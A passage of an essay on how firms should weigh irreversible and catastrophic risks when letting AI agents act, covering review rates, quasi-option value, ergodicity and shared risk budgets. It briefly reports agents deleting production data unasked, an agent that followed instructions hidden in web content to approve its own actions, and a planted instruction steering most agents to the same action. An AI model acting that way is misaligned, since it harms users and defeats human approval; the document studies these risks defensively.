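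Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 (a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Deleting rows from a production database counted as 7. Harm of 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

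This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. It covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that let the company use their data. Users could also choose their mode to suit the task. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall. The count also does not distinguish a 7 from a 10, so it cannot show which mode has the heavier tail of losses.

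### When review removes one-seventh of the risk

If people stop only 13.6% of dangerous actions, sending an action to a person removes about one-seventh of its risk. Review would reduce the expected loss from the bulk deletion in the earlier examples from $500 to $432. That $68 reduction costs $2, so the review is worth having, but a firm would be badly wrong to regard the deletion as safe afterwards.

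For the permissions change, review may not be worth even $2. At a chance of 1 in 10 million and a $50 million loss, it would remove only 68 cents of a $5 expected loss. The possible loss would have to reach about $147 million, instead of $20 million, before the review paid for itself. At $50 million, expected loss would therefore favour running the more dangerous-looking action without review. The calculation is correct, but it offers little reassurance.

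The testers' lower catch rate also changes the decision under the safety-first ceiling. If reviewers catch 90% of faults, a review cuts the deletion's chance of closing the firm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, which is below the ceiling of 1 in 50,000. At the testers' catch rate, a review cuts the chance only to about 1 in 11,600, so the firm must refuse the deletion or find a better check.

### Rare and clearly marked reviews

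The testers were working through routine prompts in someone else's codebase, and nothing they cared about would break. An engineer who gets two requests a month, each with a warning that it could destroy the company's data, has more reason to read them. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read some requests before answering. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

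Hospitals provide some evidence that marking helps. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of warnings about dangerous drug combinations. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe warnings where the system ranked warnings by severity, and 34% of them where it did not. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and accepting a warning is easier than finding a fault in a command that has no warning.

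The prompt also has to show what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In most of those, people had turned the prompts off, but in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

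Showing people fewer permission prompts does not by itself stop them from approving overreaching actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do, what it had to ask about and what it must never do. They saw fewer prompts about overreaching actions than people using other designs, yet approved more of those actions. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

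A firm can measure how often its reviewers miss dangerous requests by planting fake ones. If they catch 30 out of 30, the rule of three puts their miss rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. That is far easier to establish than an agent failure probability of one in a million. But 30 planted requests would make a normally rare review common, and reviewers who expect tests may behave differently.

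### Which rule depends least on p?

For the $50 million permissions change, the rules require very different evidence before the agent may act alone. The table keeps the $2 threshold for expected loss and CVaR.

| Rule | What the firm must show | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | p below 1 in 25 million | 75 million |
| CVaR of the worst 1% | p below 1 in 2.5 billion | 7.5 billion |
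| Safety-first ceiling | p below 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Lexicographic safety | p no higher than for any alternative | No fixed number |
| Minimax | That the disaster is not plausible | Trials alone cannot show it |
| Hard prohibition | Nothing, since the agent may not act | None |

The ceiling is the only rule here that a large firm could plausibly satisfy from its own records. This is possible because the ceiling ignores the size of the loss, so the same 150,000 trials would be enough to approve a change that could cost $5 billion. A lexicographic rule is the most sensitive to errors in p, because the slightest difference between two estimates determines the choice.

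Minimax and a hard prohibition depend least on p, though the firm still needs a rough idea of it to decide what is plausible or what to ban. If a person can make the change safely for $200, the ban pays for itself when the agent's p is above 1 in 250,000. The firm's 10,000 clean changes only put p below about 1 in 3,300, so the firm cannot tell from its record whether the ban is worth its cost.

In a blog post about the August study, the developer Simon Willison accepted that the classifier beats constant prompts but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He would prefer to find ways to run agents productively without access to data or tools that could do harm. A firm could apply this to the permissions change by withholding the credential the agent would need.

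## What irreversibility adds to a large loss

A firm that withholds a credential from an agent can still grant it next week, but once it lets the agent delete the only copy of a database, it cannot reverse that decision. A review rule might need to account for this irreversibility separately from the size of the loss, or the firm might only need to enter a larger L.

Much of the difference belongs in L. Cass Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) compares 200 deaths from air pollution with 200 illnesses. The deaths are worse partly because they are permanent, so permanence here is part of the harm's seriousness. Permanence alone does not justify special care, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, and every act is irreversible in the sense that nobody can get back the time it took. But an irreversible act also removes the chance to use what the firm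 learns later, and a larger L does not capture that.

### The value of waiting a month

Suppose a firm could save $100 in storage fees by deleting an old archive. There is a 5% chance that somebody will need the archive, and losing it would then cost $1,500. The expected loss is $75, so deleting the archive now is worth $25 on average.

An audit that ends in a month will show whether anyone needs the archive. If the firm waits for the result, it pays $10 more in storage, so deleting the archive saves only $90. But the firm can keep the archive if someone needs it.

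| Option | Not needed (95%) | Needed (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $100 | −$1,400 | $25 |
| Keep for good | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait a month, then decide | $90 | $0 | $85.50 |

Whatever the value of L, expected loss gives the right answer here only if someone lists waiting as an option. A firm that compares only deleting the archive with keeping it for good will delete it. If the firm triples L because deletion is permanent, it will keep the archive for good, which is worth even less on average than deleting it.

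The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, who considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call the gain quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as the difference between deciding after the uncertainty ends and deciding before:

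quasi-option value = E[max(delete, keep)] − max(E[delete], E[keep])

The first term is the average value of making the better choice in each outcome, which is $85.50 for the archive. The second term is the value of the single choice that is best on average. If the firm had to commit today to what it would do in a month, that choice would be to delete, which would be worth $90 − $75 = $15. The quasi-option value is the difference, $70.50.

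This value is never negative, because a firm can always ignore what it learns. It also does not depend on risk aversion, so a firm that cares only about average outcomes still has a reason to delay an action it cannot undo.

Fisher equates quasi-option value with the value of being able to postpone an investment, but the two are equal only when waiting would be the best choice even without new information. Here, without new information, the firm would delete now for $25. Being able to postpone is therefore worth $60.50, which is $10 less than the quasi-option value because the delay costs $10.

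According to the OECD, the usual cost-benefit rule needs this adjustment when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Without the audit, waiting would be worth only $15, and the firm should delete the archive now. Even an imperfect audit can make waiting worthwhile, if it would reveal about one in seven of the cases in which somebody needs the archive. Leaving an agent's request in a queue for a month does not help if nobody looks into it during that time.

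If the firm could restore a deleted archive for $50, the same 5% chance of needing it would hardly matter. Deleting the archive now would be worth $97.50, and the firm would have no reason to wait.

### When waiting is irreversible too

Delay can also cause permanent harm. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that thieves will copy the archive during the extra month, which would cost the firm $100,000. That risk lowers the value of waiting by $100, so the firm should delete the archive now.

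American courts have faced this problem with injunctions, orders that stop a project while a case continues. Sunstein describes how some appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and so usually granted an injunction, unless the injunction itself would do irreparable harm. Blocking a logging road, for example, could leave diseased trees standing and let the infection spread through the forest. The Supreme Court later rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on each side.

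Delaying a permissions change may also cause permanent losses if the change would close a security hole. A firm should compare the permanent losses from acting with those from waiting, and it cannot do that if its review form covers only the harm the action might cause.

### Can detection and recovery make up for permanence?

Nagaraj and Lee multiply probability, severity and reach, and count as severity only the part of a loss that the firm fails to recover. A firm that detects 90% of mistaken payments in time and gets back 80% of those recovers 72% of the money. If repair is impossible, the firm recovers nothing, however good its detection is.

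The three factors also tend to get worse together. In one simulation, an attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable share from 85% to 25%, and multiplies the reach by 2.5. Multiplying the factors' averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average is $1,775. A firm that estimates the factors separately could therefore miss more than half of its expected loss.

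Their main proof concerns a limit on the tail. Suppose a firm requires the CVaR of the worst 1% of sessions to be no more than $2,500. In about 0.6% of sessions, the agent takes an action that causes at least $50,000 of irreversible harm. Better detection and recovery can reduce all other losses almost to zero, but they leave these losses unchanged. The formula for the CVaR of a rare loss, p × L / α, then gives a minimum of

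0.006 × $50,000 / 0.01 = $30,000

This is 12 times the limit. Most of the irreversible losses in the simulation are well above $50,000, so the actual minimum is about $148,000. No amount of spending on detection or recovery can bring it down to $2,500, so the firm has to make the harmful actions impossible, for instance by removing a permission. The cheapest solution makes about 99% of them impossible, even though prevention costs four times as much per unit as review.

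The figures are invented, but the argument does not depend on them. A firm can do this calculation before it runs the agent, using only a probability and a minimum loss. If the result is above the firm's limit, it needs prevention.

### Does approval before execution count as prevention?

The proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action. That is reasonable when a person reads a log afterward, but not when a person must approve the action before it runs. Nagaraj and Lee do not make this assumption in their simulation, where reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they check. More review reduces catastrophes there, but the reviewers have limited capacity, and about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions still end in a catastrophe, or 660 a year at a million sessions a year.

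They concede that if review stops a share q of the irreversible actions, the minimum must be multiplied by 1 − q. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous coding commands gives two values to try:

| Check before the action runs | Share stopped | CVaR that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $148,000 |
| Paid testers | 13.6% | $128,000 |
| Claude Code's classifier | 89% | $16,000 |
| Check that just meets the limit | 98.3% | $2,500 |
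| Permission removed | 100% | $0 |

The experiment did not involve financial losses, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. But they show that approval can replace prevention only if the reviewer is nearly perfect. A firm that relies on ordinary approvals would still be far above its limit.

In a later chapter, Nagaraj and Lee do count a confirmation step as prevention. They consider an action that becomes permanent the instant it starts. A monitor can detect it only after it is over, so adding monitors does not change the probability of catastrophe. If such actions occur on average once in ten years, the chance of at least one in a year is about 9.5%, however many monitors the firm has. A confirmation step or a settlement delay puts time between the agent's decision and the moment the action becomes permanent. Someone can then stop the action if that gap is longer than it takes to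 notice the problem and respond.

Approval before execution is therefore designed to prevent harm, because the agent cannot complete the action alone, but how much harm it prevents depends on the person who approves. A spending cap at a bank's payment gateway and read-only access to a database don't have that weakness.

The timing of the approval matters too. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once they have built it. He wanted courts to consider this when deciding whether to halt a project whose effects officials had not yet studied. An engineer may be similarly reluctant to refuse when an agent that has spent four hours moving a database asks to delete the original. It would be better for the agent to ask before it starts the move and again before the deletion.

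### Making actions easier to undo

Sunstein suggests that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that it is useful to ask what reversing an effect would cost. People can replant a forest, but at great expense and over many years. The difficulty of reversal can also vary widely within one type of agent action, such as disclosing confidential information. If an agent publishes a password, the firm can change it within minutes, and little harm follows unless someone has already used it. If the agent publishes a patient's diagnosis, the firm cannot make it private again.

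A firm can often lower the cost of reversal before it lets an agent act:

| Measure | How it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | The firm restores an earlier copy | The agent can delete the copy too, or the copy is old |
| Delayed deletion | The system hides the data and erases it later | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
| Dry run | The system lists what a command would do without running it | Nobody reads the list, or the real system behaves differently |
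| Staged release | The system applies a change to a few users first | The damage appears only after the change has reached everyone |

These measures act on different factors in Nagaraj and Lee's product. Backups and delayed deletion increase the share of a loss that the firm can recover. A dry run lowers the probability of a harmful action, and a staged release limits its reach.

The benefit of delayed deletion depends on how quickly people notice a mistake. The bulk deletion in the earlier examples has an expected loss of $500. Suppose the system keeps deleted data for 48 hours, as Railway now does after the PocketOS deletion, and staff notice 90% of wrong deletions within that time. The expected loss then falls to $50. But if the data is an archive that someone opens about once every 90 days, the chance of anyone looking for it within 48 hours is about 2%. The expected loss would still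 be about $489, so the firm should keep deleted archives for much longer than deleted data that people use every day.

A staged release could change the decision on the permissions change. Suppose the change affects 100 firms and a fault would cost each of them $500,000, or $50 million in total. The operator applies it to one firm and waits a day, which is long enough to reveal 80% of faults. The average loss from a fault falls to

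0.8 × $500,000 + 0.2 × $50 million = $10.4 million

At a probability of 1 in 10 million, the expected loss drops from $5 to about $1, so a $2 review of the change is no longer worth its cost. But the one firm that tested the change could still suffer a permanent loss, so the operator should choose a firm with little sensitive data or use a test account.

Sometimes permanence is the goal, as when a customer asks a clinic to erase their records and does not want a copy to survive for 90 days. Sunstein notes that people will also pay to give up flexibility when they expect pressure or short-sightedness to lead them to choose badly later. A firm that does not trust the agent, or its own staff, to judge exceptions well can give up flexibility by adopting a hard prohibition.

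### Magentic-UI's action guard

Some agent systems already sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft in which agents browse the web, run code and handle files while a person supervises. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe its "action guard", which checks each action before it runs. The developer labels every type of action in advance:

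| Can the action be irreversible? | Example | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Uploading a file | Asks the user |
| Maybe | Clicking a button | Sends the action to a language model, which decides whether to ask the user |
| Never | Scrolling a page | Lets the action run |

The middle label is needed because one click might open a menu and another might buy a plane ticket. Under its instructions, the model must require approval if an action could cause irreversible changes, would take complex steps to undo, or could affect privacy, security or other people. It should also ask whenever it is unsure. It should therefore ask the user before submitting a form, sending an email or making a purchase, but not before typing an ordinary search.

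In a study with 12 users, participants wanted approvals for payments, emails and subscriptions. Six thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart, which they saw as low risk. Their view fits the idea of quasi-option value. The user can still decide at the checkout, so asking for approval earlier uses up attention without preserving any choice.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system on 24 attacks and risky requests. None succeeded with the default protections, though the guard did not stop all of them. In one test, a user asked the agent to print the system's environment variables, which often include passwords. The agent complied, and the only reason nothing leaked was that it was running in an isolated container with no real passwords. When the researchers switched the protections off, the agent followed instructions hidden in web content to log in to its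 own control page and approve its own actions, so an approval step is useful only if the agent cannot operate it.

Fixed labels also cannot reflect whether a good copy of the data exists. A firm could improve the guard by having it check for a recent, separate backup before deciding how to treat a deletion. The same command would then get a different label if the backup failed.

### Harms that no payment can restore

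A firm can replace lost money with other money, but it cannot replace a patient who dies because an agent entered the wrong dose, or restore the privacy of one whose diagnosis the agent sent to an employer. Sunstein's other account of irreversibility concerns such losses. He argues that when people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they often mean that the species was unique and that nothing else can take its place. Sunstein (2018) adds in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that even when someone can do something to make up for a loss, outsiders may never know whether it was enough.

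A loss can be finitely bad even if money cannot replace it. People value their friends in a different way from money, but they limit what they will spend to visit them. Parents take some precautions to protect their children and decide against others. So the irreplaceability of a loss does not by itself justify a lexicographic rule, but it is a reason not to treat compensation as if it cancelled the harm. A hospital that expects to pay $1 million after a fatal error should not set L at $1 million, because the payment does not bring the patient back.

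Nagaraj and Lee argue that no defensible exchange rate turns an exposed customer record into a sum of money, so they propose separate tail limits for financial loss, data exposure and breaches of regulations. Under these limits, a firm cannot make up for leaking more records by losing less money.

The limits still imply an exchange rate between data exposure and compliance harm. In the worked example, tightening the data limit by one unit requires 0.48 units of extra safeguards, and tightening the compliance limit by one unit requires 0.30. If the firm is content with both limits, it is acting as though a unit of data exposure were about 1.6 times as bad as a unit of compliance harm. Sunstein likewise thinks people cannot avoid putting at least an implicit price on such losses. The firm can calculate this rate and ask whether it would defend it to the people whose records it holds.

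## What happens when small risks are taken again and again

A firm can estimate a permanent loss correctly for one action and still go wrong when its agents take the same risk thousands of times a day. Adding up each action's expected loss gives the right total if the firm can carry on after every loss. If one of those losses would close the firm, the total doesn't account for the firm being unable to continue.

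### From one in a million to 63%

Let p be the chance that one action causes a disaster, and suppose the actions are independent. One action goes safely with probability 1 − p, and n actions in a row go safely with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent takes a one-in-a-million risk of disaster a million times, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

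| Actions at p = 1 in a million | Chance of at least one disaster | Average number of disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 500,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 2 million | 86% | 2 |
| 5 million | 99.3% | 5 |

The average number of disasters rises in proportion to the number of actions, but the chance of at least one flattens as it approaches 100%. Doubling the number of actions always less than doubles this chance. If the chance is P after n actions, it is P × (2 − P) after 2n actions. Going from 100,000 actions to 200,000, for example, raises it from 9.5% to 18.1%. Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula but mistakenly say that, when p is small, doubling the number of steps before a review raises the chance "super-linearly", which would mean that it more than doubles.

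The result also depends on the actions being independent. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the agent's model has a flaw that would cause a disaster once in every 1,000 actions. The average risk per action is still one in a million, and the average number of disasters in a million actions still one. But the chance of having any disaster is only about 0.1%, because the firm will probably have none and will otherwise have about 1,000. A firm that could not survive even one disaster is therefore much safer than it would be if the risks were independent.

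### When the first loss is also the last

Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $1 and a review costs $2, so an expected-loss rule lets the action run without review. Over a million actions, reviewing everything would cost $2 million and prevent at most $1 million of losses on average. For a large bank that could absorb such a loss every year, skipping the reviews is the right decision.

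Now suppose that a $1 million loss would close the firm. Each action earns $10, and reviewers catch 90% of faults. The firm plans to take a million actions this year:

| Policy | Average profit if losses simply add | Average profit if the first loss closes the firm | Chance of surviving the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $9 million | $5.7 million | 37% |
| Review everything | $7.9 million | $7.5 million | 90% |

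The chance of surviving applies only if a loss would close the firm. Without reviews, such a firm completes about 632,000 actions on average before the year ends or a disaster stops it. Adding up the actions separately counts earnings from another 368,000 actions that the firm never takes. Skipping the reviews leaves the firm $1.8 million worse off, but this error makes it look $1.1 million better.

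The gap is larger over the firm's whole life. The average number of actions before a disaster is 1/p, which is 1 million without reviews and 10 million with them. The firm earns about $10 million in total without reviews. With them, it earns $8 per action after paying the reviewers, or about $80 million. If g is the gain from each action and s is the share of faults that reviewers catch, reviewing every action is worthwhile when

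s × g > c

The result does not depend on the probability p, because a smaller chance of ruin also gives the firm a longer expected future, and so more to lose. This holds only if nothing else would end the firm first. If the firm expects to close for other reasons after about 20 million actions, and the chance of ruin per action is one in a billion, reviewing every action would cut its lifetime profit by nearly a fifth.

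A defender of expected loss can fix the original calculation by including the value of the firm's lost future in L. If the firm never reviews anything, its future is worth about $9 million, so L is $10 million and the expected loss from one unreviewed action is $10. If it always reviews, its future is worth about $79 million, so L is $80 million and the expected loss from skipping one review is $80. A $2 review is worthwhile in both cases, but L is eight times larger in the second, so the correct L for one action depends on how the firm will treat all the later ones.

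### A coin that pays on average

A process is non-ergodic if the average over many parallel cases differs from what happens to one case over time. Ruin is an extreme example, but a process can be non-ergodic even if nobody is ever ruined. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics*, illustrates this with a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails.

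A player who starts with $100 and plays twice is equally likely to end with $225, $90, $90 or $36. The average is $110.25, a gain of 5% a round, but three of the four outcomes are losses. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over many rounds, heads and tails come up about equally often, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth |
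|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players are ahead. A few who got unusually many heads have won so much that they raise the average.

A trading agent that reinvests all of a firm's money is in much the same position as this player. An agent that issues $50 refunds for a firm with $10 million is in a different position, because each mistake costs such a small share of the firm's money that the losses add up with almost no compounding. The average is therefore a better guide when each action puts a smaller share of the firm's wealth at stake.

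### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly published a rule for choosing how much to bet. The player picks the share of wealth f that gives the highest average logarithm of wealth after each round, which is also the share that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. In the coin game, the average logarithm grows each round by

½ × log(1 + 0.5f) + ½ × log(1 − 0.4f)

This is highest when f is 25%.

| Share of wealth bet each round | Growth of the average | Growth for a typical player |
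|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 100% | 5% | −5% |

A player who bets a quarter of their wealth on each flip gets steadily richer, while a player who bets everything on the same coin ends up poor. A firm could use this reasoning to limit the share of its money that a trading agent may risk at once, even if it cannot improve the agent's decisions.

The Kelly rule is less useful when an action could bankrupt the firm. Mathematicians call bankruptcy an absorbing state, one that a process cannot leave. Because the rule uses the same logarithm as Bernoulli, it counts losing everything as infinitely bad. It would refuse an action with a one-in-a-million chance of ruin whether the firm planned to take it once or a million times. The chance of ruin is one in a million in the first case and 63% in the second, and a good rule ought to treat them differently.

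### Does expected utility assume parallel universes?

Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, thinks economics went wrong by judging gambles on an average over possible outcomes. He argues that people live through one sequence of events and cannot share in the winnings of their copies across a "multiverse", so they should maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. When wealth multiplies, as in the coin game, this leads to the same choices as Bernoulli's logarithm. For Peters, the logarithm describes how wealth grows, while economists treat it as a fact about psychology. Kelly had a similar attitude, and *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) quotes him as finding utility "too general to shed any light on the specific problems" he was studying.

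In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) extend the match to other kinds of growth. When gains and losses add, for example, people following the growth rule should maximise average money. The same person should therefore be more cautious when gains and losses multiply than when they add. Peters reports an experiment in Copenhagen that tested this on 18 people, who each made 312 choices between gambles for fixed sums and 312 between gambles for a percentage of their money. All of them were more cautious with the percentages, as he predicted.

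In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reject the claim that expected utility assumes ergodicity. They say the theory ranks probability distributions and applies to a choice that one person makes once. The average can be a sensible way to compare options even if nobody receives it, just as people consider many outcomes in everyday life that never happen.

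They also give an example in which the growth rule makes a terrible choice. Someone with $10,000 must pick one of two processes, each lasting three rounds:

- Process A divides the person's wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent.
- Process B multiplies it by 10 in each round with probability 99.99%, and otherwise divides it by a number with 200,000 zeros.

Process B has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. But its rare disaster is so extreme that its average growth rate is lower than process A's, so A ranks higher under the growth rule.

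Doctor and colleagues also dispute the Copenhagen experiment. It paid participants based on only ten randomly chosen rounds, so the amounts they saw during the game were not what they would take home. The effects of percentage gambles are also harder to work out, and people are often more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. Either problem could explain some of the change in behaviour without the growth rule.

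Peters published a one-page answer in the same journal, *Reply to: Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (2020). In a version of their paper dated September 2026, Peters and Adamou still hold that expected utility has no necessary connection to what a person will experience, and that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". They define the growth rule for situations in which uncertainty shrinks over time, so that one option almost certainly ends up ahead. This suggests an answer to the example with two processes, since three rounds are far too few for that. But it also means that the growth rule has to be combined with some other rule when an agent will take an action only a few times.

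In a related objection, the economists Matthew Ford and John Kay argued in 2023 that the growth rule works only once no measurable uncertainty is left. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, answer that uncertainty is still large in the situations their model covers, and that experiments have found cases where the model's predictions differ from those of expected utility.

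The growth rule is not always the cautious choice either. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches for an investor dividing money between shares and a safe asset. The growth rule puts this fraction into shares:

(average return on shares − safe return) / variance of share returns

Under a common form of expected utility, the investor divides the growth rule's fraction by a number that measures their aversion to risk. If shares return 7% on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and the safe asset returns 2%, an investor following the growth rule would put 125% of their money in shares, which requires borrowing. Someone with a risk aversion of 5 would invest only 25%. The economists Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson objected decades ago that the growth rule agrees with expected utility only when risk aversion is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic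 utility.

Toda accepts that this will not persuade anyone who rejects expected utility. His own objection is that the growth rule does not cover a person who earns and spends money at several points in life. The same problem arises for a firm, which must pay wages every month and cannot wait for the long run.

### Judging whole histories

Much of the dispute disappears if a firm applies expected utility to whole histories, which cover everything that happens to the firm over the period, including when it closes. The economics researcher Matt Ford points out that any finite series of gambles can be rewritten as a single choice. A hundred rounds of the coin game become one gamble with a 14% chance of ending ahead, sometimes very far ahead. A person with logarithmic utility refuses this gamble and a person who values every dollar equally accepts it, but neither has to assume that the average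 describes a typical player.

The same approach accounts for ruin. A firm that closes in March earns nothing from April onward, so its history already includes the loss of all later gains. The $5.7 million and $7.5 million calculated earlier are average profits over whole histories.

Peters's argument still gives a good reason not to judge actions one at a time and add up the results. That shortcut works when each loss is small compared with what the firm owns and does not affect which actions the firm can take later. Most refunds meet both conditions, but an action that could close the firm meets neither.

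His point about pooling also holds. An insurer that covers 1,000 firms with independent risks will see close to the average result and can reasonably base its prices on that average. But each firm goes through only one sequence of outcomes, and a claim paid after it has closed may not bring it back.

### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

Several agents acting at once can also do more damage than any of them could alone. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents in *The Irreversibility Budget*. Each agent handled one product line, could spend up to $50,000 per order, and had a limit on how often it could order. The company would risk at most $250,000 in unrecoverable losses over a trading day.

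On a typical day, the agents ordered independently and stayed within the company's limit. But partway through each simulated day, a supplier's price alert gave all of them an apparently sensible reason to buy right away, and each became 100 times more likely to place an order at any given moment. The median order was about $15,000, and the company could recover an average of 75% of an order's value if it had to cancel.

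Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times with only the separate checks on each agent. Every order passed its checks, and the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs. The average loss was 2.4 times the limit, or about $600,000.

They then added a shared budget. Before each order, software outside the agents' control charged the budget 52% of the order's value, which was enough to cover the unrecoverable loss in 95% of cases. The software refused any order whose charge would take the total above $250,000. The company's losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs, so the chance of exceeding it was below 1.3%, with 95% confidence. Losses averaged 48% of the limit because the software charged 52% for orders that lost 25% of their value on average.

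The gap widened as the company added agents:

| Agents | Average loss with separate checks, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

With the shared budget, the average stayed near 0.48 at every size. The figure of 48 is high partly because the researchers kept the limit at $250,000 while the number of agents grew. Losses rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents, so a company that raised its limit at the same rate would have exceeded it by about 2.4 times at any size. The separate checks fail in either case because none of them counts what the other agents have spent.

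The shared budget also blocked more of the money when attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones. The separate checks let the whole amount through. The budget allowed $459,000, however small the payments were, because they used up the budget according to the money at risk, not the number of payments.

### The work that the budget refused

This safety meant losing some orders. The shared budget allowed every routine order before the price alert but only 14% of those the alert prompted. Once the budget ran out, it also blocked routine orders until the next day. Some of the refused orders may have been good purchases, since the agents had a sensible reason to buy, but the study does not estimate what the company lost by missing them.

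Allowing an authority to approve up to 50 extra orders restored 93% of the work after the alert and added $75,000 of approved risk. When each group of agents had its own smaller budget and one group misbehaved, the other groups completed 89% of their work instead of 48%. Making the shared budget larger was riskier. With a budget twice the company's limit, losses exceeded the limit in up to 33% of runs.

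Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all agents once observed losses reach the limit. When information about losses arrived instantly, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. When it was delayed by as long as the burst of orders lasted, they reached 2.2 times the limit, almost as bad as with no shared control. A circuit breaker reacts to losses that have already happened, so it works poorly for actions that nobody can undo.

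### When the charges are wrong

The shared budget limits the total of its charges, which is the same as limiting losses only if the charges are accurate. The researchers tested several ways in which they might not be:

| Problem | Runs in which losses exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| Attackers' final transfers carry the label "refundable" | 77% |
| The price alert also cuts recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
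| The same fall in recovery, with charges corrected after a short delay | 39% |

When recovery falls to 25%, the company loses $7,500 on an average $10,000 order, but the budget still charges $5,200. Because the alert affects all the orders at once, the errors do not cancel out. The short delay in the last row was a tenth of the length of the burst, and doubling the delay made the correction useless.

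Charging too much is safer but can stop nearly all work. When the charges were four times too high, the agents carried out only 5% of the orders by value. A firm would notice that its agents had stopped buying, but it would get no warning that charges were too low until the money was gone.

The simulation assumes that one event can push many agents into the same action. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler checked this against 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. When different agents read the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action. This is good evidence that agents respond alike to a shared trigger, but it doesn't measure how much money a real company would lose.

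The budget has a larger problem with rare disasters. Each action is charged its 5% value at risk, which is zero for a permissions change with a 1-in-10-million chance of a $50 million loss. The agent could therefore make any number of such changes without using up the budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler accept that value at risk may be the wrong measure. Charging expected loss instead would at least deduct $5 for each change.

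If the loss would close the firm, the firm could cap the total probability of that loss over a year, because a ceiling on each action does not limit the total. Suppose it will accept a 1% chance of ruin a year. If each action carries a one-in-a-million risk, its agents could take about 10,000 actions in total before a person had to take over.

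## Do strict safety rules forbid everything?

The lower a firm sets its limit on the yearly chance of ruin, the fewer actions its agents may take, and at a limit of zero they may take none. Critics think every strict safety rule ends up there. Their argument, the paralysis objection, goes as follows:

1. A strict safety rule forbids any option that carries some chance of disaster.
2. Every action carries some chance of disaster, however small.
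3. Doing nothing carries some chance of disaster too.
4. The rule therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) supports the second premise with the example of promises. Almost any action might break a forgotten promise, so someone who must never risk breaking a promise can do nothing. Similarly, even an AI agent's request to count the rows in a table might crash an overloaded database.

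### The precautionary principle

The third premise is central to Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle. In its strong form, this principle requires governments to block anything that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. Santa Clara University's *Six approaches to making ethical decisions in cases of uncertainty and risk* gives the example of new medicines, which most countries approve slowly to avoid widespread harm. Sunstein points out that slow approval also costs lives, because some patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. The principle therefore forbids both approving the drug quickly and delaying it. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

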